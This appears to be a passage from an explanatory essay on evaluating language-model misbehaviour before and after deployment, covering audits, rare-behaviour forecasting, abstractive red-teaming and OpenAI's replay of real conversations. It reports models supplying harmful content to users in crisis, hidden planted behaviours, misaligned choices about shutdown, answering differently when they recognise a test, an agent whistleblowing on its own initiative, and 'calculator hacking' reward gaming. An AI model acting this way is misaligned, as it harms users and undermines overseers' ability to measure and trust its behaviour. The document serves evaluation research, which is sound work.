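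Newer models also give answers that are hard to classify as good or bad. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on an audit in which Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users in a mental health crisis. The newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But many answers advised the user to seek help and also supplied the harmful material the user had asked for. A judge has to score the two parts separately to record both the improvement and the remaining problem. *Toward a public science of model behavior* points out that even a well-written rubric usually measures a stand-in for the harm that matters.

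Checking the failures a search reports doesn't show how many others it missed. *AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing methods on 56 models in which researchers had planted hidden behaviours, including flattery. Another model investigates each one 16 times with each set of tools. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can count what the investigations miss.

### From a small sample to many users

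A failure rate describes only the mix of prompts that produced it. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to turn developers' published rules into 2,360 test prompts and to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent compliance with Anthropic's rules. This doesn't mean that 16 percent of users would see a rule broken, because the prompts were written to test the rules and most users have other aims.

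Even a sample with the right mix of prompts can miss rare failures. Two prompts may both get a good answer on the first try, although one fails once in 100 tries and the other once in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, the share of sampled answers that show the unwanted behaviour. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably with the number of prompts.

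Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log Q(n)), and fit the line

log(1/n) = a · ψ + b

to the ten highest scores in the sample. The line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the upper ends of many distributions with a few standard shapes. It implies that −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

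For example, suppose a test with 1,000 prompts gives Q(100) = 0.1 percent and Q(1,000) = 1 percent for bad financial advice. Then −log Q falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a drop of one third. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 3.07 at 10,000 prompts and 2.05 at 100,000. The worst prompt in 10,000 would produce bad advice about 4.6 percent of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 13 percent. Someone who had read one answer to each of the original 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

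Failures can also become likely without any especially bad prompt. The chance of at least one failure, with one answer to each prompt, is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 prompts each have a failure rate of one in 100,000, this comes to 63 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misaligned choices, among other behaviours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, standing instructions that give a chat model a job and a personality. The target model then answered multiple-choice questions, such as whether to make a change that would temporarily shut it down. The researchers took samples in which no system prompt made the model prefer the misaligned option, and forecast from them what share of all the prompts would. The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 11. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was typically wrong by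 a factor of more than 12,000.

A forecast within about a factor of ten is useful when direct testing has found no failures. But the larger sets of prompts were at most 1,000 times the size of the samples, and the sets and samples came from the same source. Jones and colleagues didn't study users whose prompts differ from the testers'. They also warn that a search optimised to find a behaviour may find cases too rare to matter in use.

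In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) search for bad answers in a way that also estimates their probability. They use a surrogate model's word vectors to turn a random list of numbers into a prompt. They then move towards worse answers in stages and multiply the probabilities of the stages, as Webb and colleagues had done for classifiers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models gave extremely long answers, but the estimates changed substantially with a different surrogate. They say that their figures are for comparing models under controlled conditions and don't estimate rates in deployment. Their method also has no step that makes the prompts resemble what people write.

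### Searching for kinds of question

One way to keep a search close to real use is to look for whole categories of questions that often get bad answers. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, 2026) used public collections of real chats to train one model to propose categories and another to write questions that fit them. A category might be "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." A scoring model rates how badly each answer breaks a rule, such as a ban on sexism, and the category's score combines the ratings for many questions. A filter penalises questions that openly ask for bad behaviour.

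One version of the search uses reinforcement learning to improve the model that proposes categories. Another collects the questions with the worst answers, has a language model describe what they have in common, and tests new questions that fit the description. Both found higher-scoring categories than random sampling did with the same number of questions. The same scoring model guided the search and scored the results, so its errors could inflate the advantage.

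Questions about future technology were far more likely to produce claims that AI would rule humanity when they were in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. As with the orange minivan in snow, several harmless conditions together caused the failure. A single strange prompt couldn't produce this result, because the score covers many questions. But few users may ask for such a list, so estimating how often users would meet the failure requires both the category's failure rate and how often people ask such questions.

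### Tests that look like tests

If a model recognises a test, the test may miss a failure that users would see. The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests* describes a study in which researchers gave chatbots psychiatric questionnaires. When the whole questionnaire appeared at once, ChatGPT and Grok often recognised it and gave "healthy" answers. When the same questions appeared one at a time, the symptom scores rose significantly.

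An odd scenario can also create a failure. *What can be learned from scary demos?* examines a test in which an AI agent reported wrongdoing on its own initiative. The agent had a separate tool for contacting auditors and an instruction to decide for itself when to use its tools. Making the set-up less strange, for instance by removing that instruction and merging the tools, stopped the behaviour. The experiment covered only a model with its reasoning turned off, but it shows how much an alarming result can depend on details a real user's task wouldn't contain.

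Real usage data can make simulated users more convincing. Axios reports that for the mental health audit, OpenAI and Anthropic scanned user chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users talk more like real ones. This should have helped, but measuring how much would require comparing the simulated conversations with real ones.

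### Comparison with real conversations

OpenAI made such a comparison by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A judge counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then counted them again in real use after the model's release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

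The researchers compared these forecasts with ones based on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In the 13 comparable cases where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times, while the challenging prompts predicted it seven times, about as often as guessing would. Both methods used prompts from real users, so artificial wording can't explain the difference. The likely cause is selection, which also distorted comparisons on ImageNet-A. Prompts chosen because they made an older model misbehave may be a poor guide to how a new model will behave with other users.

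Replay had mixed success in predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of the predicted 1.7. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the tools and other conditions had been simulated perfectly. Conversations with an older model were therefore a fairly good guide to how people would use the new one.

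Models suspected they were being tested about as often in replayed conversations as in real traffic, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. The same judge produced the forecasts and the final counts, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge was right. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to targeted tests, which are still needed for failures too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary chats.

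Outside researchers can't normally see a company's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats. Williams and colleagues found that replaying WildChat gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Researchers could also use it to estimate how often users would meet a failure found by a search. If one conversation in 10,000 fits a category like those of Rahn and colleagues, and the target model gives a bad answer to 30 percent of such questions, users would meet that failure in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations.
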